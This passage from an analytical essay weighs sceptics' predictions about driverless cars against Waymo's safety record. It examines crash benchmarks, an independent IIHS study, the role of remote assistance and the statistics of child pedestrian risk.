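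Rane and colleagues don't think the problem is insoluble either. They expect progress from models that connect words with images, and from machines that can clear up misunderstandings in conversation as people do. So neither they nor Yudkowsky supports the claim that trained systems *cannot* acquire the relevant concepts. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that published driving models don't yet respond reliably to pedestrians, as Yang and colleagues found when they erased people from images. But Luo and colleagues trained models to slow down before a blocked view, which suggests that at least some of what is missing can be learned.

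### Two sceptics' predictions

Marcus and Brooks predicted that unusual situations would hold driverless cars back. In a 2016 interview, Marcus said the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with rain, snow and anything they had not seen before. He also doubted that a system developed among relaxed Californian drivers would cope with New York. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. Marcus granted that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but he called it insane to expand everywhere without a solution to edge cases.

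Less than two months later, the Cruise car dragged a woman along the street, and Cruise never recovered. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco, by contrast, grew from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Brooks wrote in 2017 that it would be "a very long time" before Level 4 cars were on the streets, especially without a person inside. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, and 20.9 million in 2024. Brooks's prediction is hard to score exactly because he gave no date in that essay, but it was too pessimistic for large cities with mild weather.

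Brooks and Marcus predicted more accurately which situations would cause trouble. Brooks described a street cordoned off for construction, with a small "No Entry" sign and police officers directing traffic in ways a network would not understand. Nine years later, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, and one tried to get around the highway patrol. Marcus's remark that every driverless car had a person on board or someone who could help remotely also remains broadly true. They were wrong to think these weaknesses would keep the cars from operating on a large scale.

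Driving in snow remains largely untested. Waymo notes that the cities in its safety statistics have no appreciable snowfall, so those statistics can't show whether Marcus was right about snow.

### The record over 271 million miles

The conclusion of the sceptical argument is that trained systems can't drive safely, and the road record is evidence against it. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number it would expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

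| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian, with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist, with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. Seven is a small number, so the reduction for pedestrians is uncertain. If the human figure of 93 is right, the true reduction is probably between about 84 and 97 per cent.

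Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways. They count the vehicles involved, not the crashes, and divide by the miles that all vehicles drove. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. The second rate is the right comparison for a fleet that reports only its own cars.

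The researchers then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded parts of a city have more crashes per mile. They also correct for crashes that people don't report. US officials estimate that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the researchers count every 68 reported crashes as 100. Without this second correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in airbag crashes, which Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting, is the same 82 per cent, so the result doesn't depend much on the estimate.

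The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The record therefore shows that the cars are safer than the average driver, but not whether they match a careful and competent one.

### An independent count

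Teoh and colleagues used a different method to make crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers comparable. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely do. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted "maybe" as yes, which raised the driverless cars' crash count.

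Only 159 of the 736 crashes met this criterion. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The study's crash assessments were independent, but its raw data were less so, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Its results for people outside cars are also too uncertain to confirm Waymo's. Only one pedestrian crash counted, which put the rate at about a quarter of the human one, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 3 to 169 per cent of the human rate. The rate for cyclists, based on three crashes, was slightly higher than for human drivers, with a similarly wide interval.

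David Harkey, the president of IIHS, where the researchers work, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Neither comparison includes freeways, so the low crash rates don't apply to the roads covered by California's freeway ban. Almost half of the Waymo crashes in the study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also do more of their driving on these roads, lower speeds may explain part of the difference in injuries.

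Empty cars explain another part, because about half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those involving an occupied one. Empty cars can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries, since a pedestrian is just as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one.

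### What remote help contributes

The safety record reflects the work of people as well as cars. Reimer told Sataua that the cars are highly automated, not autonomous, because of the people working behind the scenes. Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most sudden collisions, so when the cars avoid those, they probably do it with almost no human help. But the situations in which cars need remote help tend to be unusual, and those are the ones that matter for the argument. When a remote agent explains a strange arrangement of cones and the car then drives through safely, the trip adds to the safety record without showing that the car could have done so alone.

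The companies won't say how often their cars receive help, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters. Outsiders also can't judge each software version separately, because Waymo combines the miles from all versions to get enough for reliable statistics. Reimer worries that the software on the road today may differ from the software that drove many of those miles. A new release can also introduce a fault, like the one behind many of the school-bus violations.

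If driving "safely" means injuring fewer people than average drivers would, then the sceptical argument's conclusion is false for Waymo's service on city streets. At least one step in the argument must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the record. The cars may have acquired some grasp of the concepts they need, or they may manage without it. Unforeseen situations may cause too few crashes to outweigh the cars' advantages in other situations. Or the people who respond to the cars' queries may supply the understanding that the cars lack.

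### What the record can't say about children

Waymo doesn't break its results down by age. Children make up a small share of the people hurt in crashes, so they have little effect on the totals. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers around adults but only slightly safer, or even less safe, around children, and the difference might not be visible in the overall figures.

Suppose that Waymo's cars have never killed a child on foot. To judge how much that would prove, one needs to know how many children average drivers would have killed over the same distance. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) counts 172 pedestrians aged 14 or under who died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2024. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there is one such death for every 18.6 billion miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is

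172 × 271.3 million / 3.2 trillion ≈ 0.015.

For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none when the expected number is *m* is e<sup>−*m*</sup>. The same calculation for other deaths shows how unusual the case of children is:

| Deaths over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the national average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, in any traffic crash | 3.3 | 4% |
| Pedestrians of any age | 0.60 | 55% |
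| Pedestrians aged 14 or under | 0.015 | 98.5% |

Average human drivers would therefore have a 98.5 per cent chance of killing no child pedestrians. Even drivers ten times as dangerous would have an 86 per cent chance. A fleet would need to drive about 56 billion miles without such a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than the national average. At five million miles a week, that would take more than 200 years.

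The national average is a poor guide to city streets, however, because it includes long motorway journeys on which drivers pass no pedestrians. Of the child pedestrian deaths with a known location, 83 per cent happened in urban areas. NHTSA estimates that 71,635 pedestrians were injured in 2024. At that rate, about six would be injured over 271.3 million miles, or nine after the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the same distance on its streets is 93 expected pedestrian-injury crashes, about ten times as many.

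If the risk to children is also ten times higher there, average drivers would have caused about 0.15 child pedestrian deaths, and the chance of no such deaths would still be 86 per cent. The distance needed would fall to 5.6 billion miles, or just over 20 years at the same pace. The factor of ten is rough, because children may be a smaller share of pedestrians in the districts and at the hours when people take taxis, and a larger share near schools.

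Injuries are common enough to be much more informative than deaths. Children made up about 9 per cent of the pedestrians injured nationally in 2024. If the same share held for the 93 crashes expected of average drivers on Waymo's streets, a child would be hurt in eight or nine of them. Average drivers would have three or fewer such crashes only about 3 per cent of the time. So if children were hurt in no more than three of Waymo's seven pedestrian-injury crashes, that would be fairly good evidence that its cars injure fewer children than average drivers do.

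The girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven injured pedestrians. Publishing the ages of the other six would allow that comparison, but seven cases are too few to show whether the cars protect children as well as they protect adults. If she was the only child, children would make up 14 per cent of the injured, with a 95 per cent interval from less than 1 per cent to 58 per cent.
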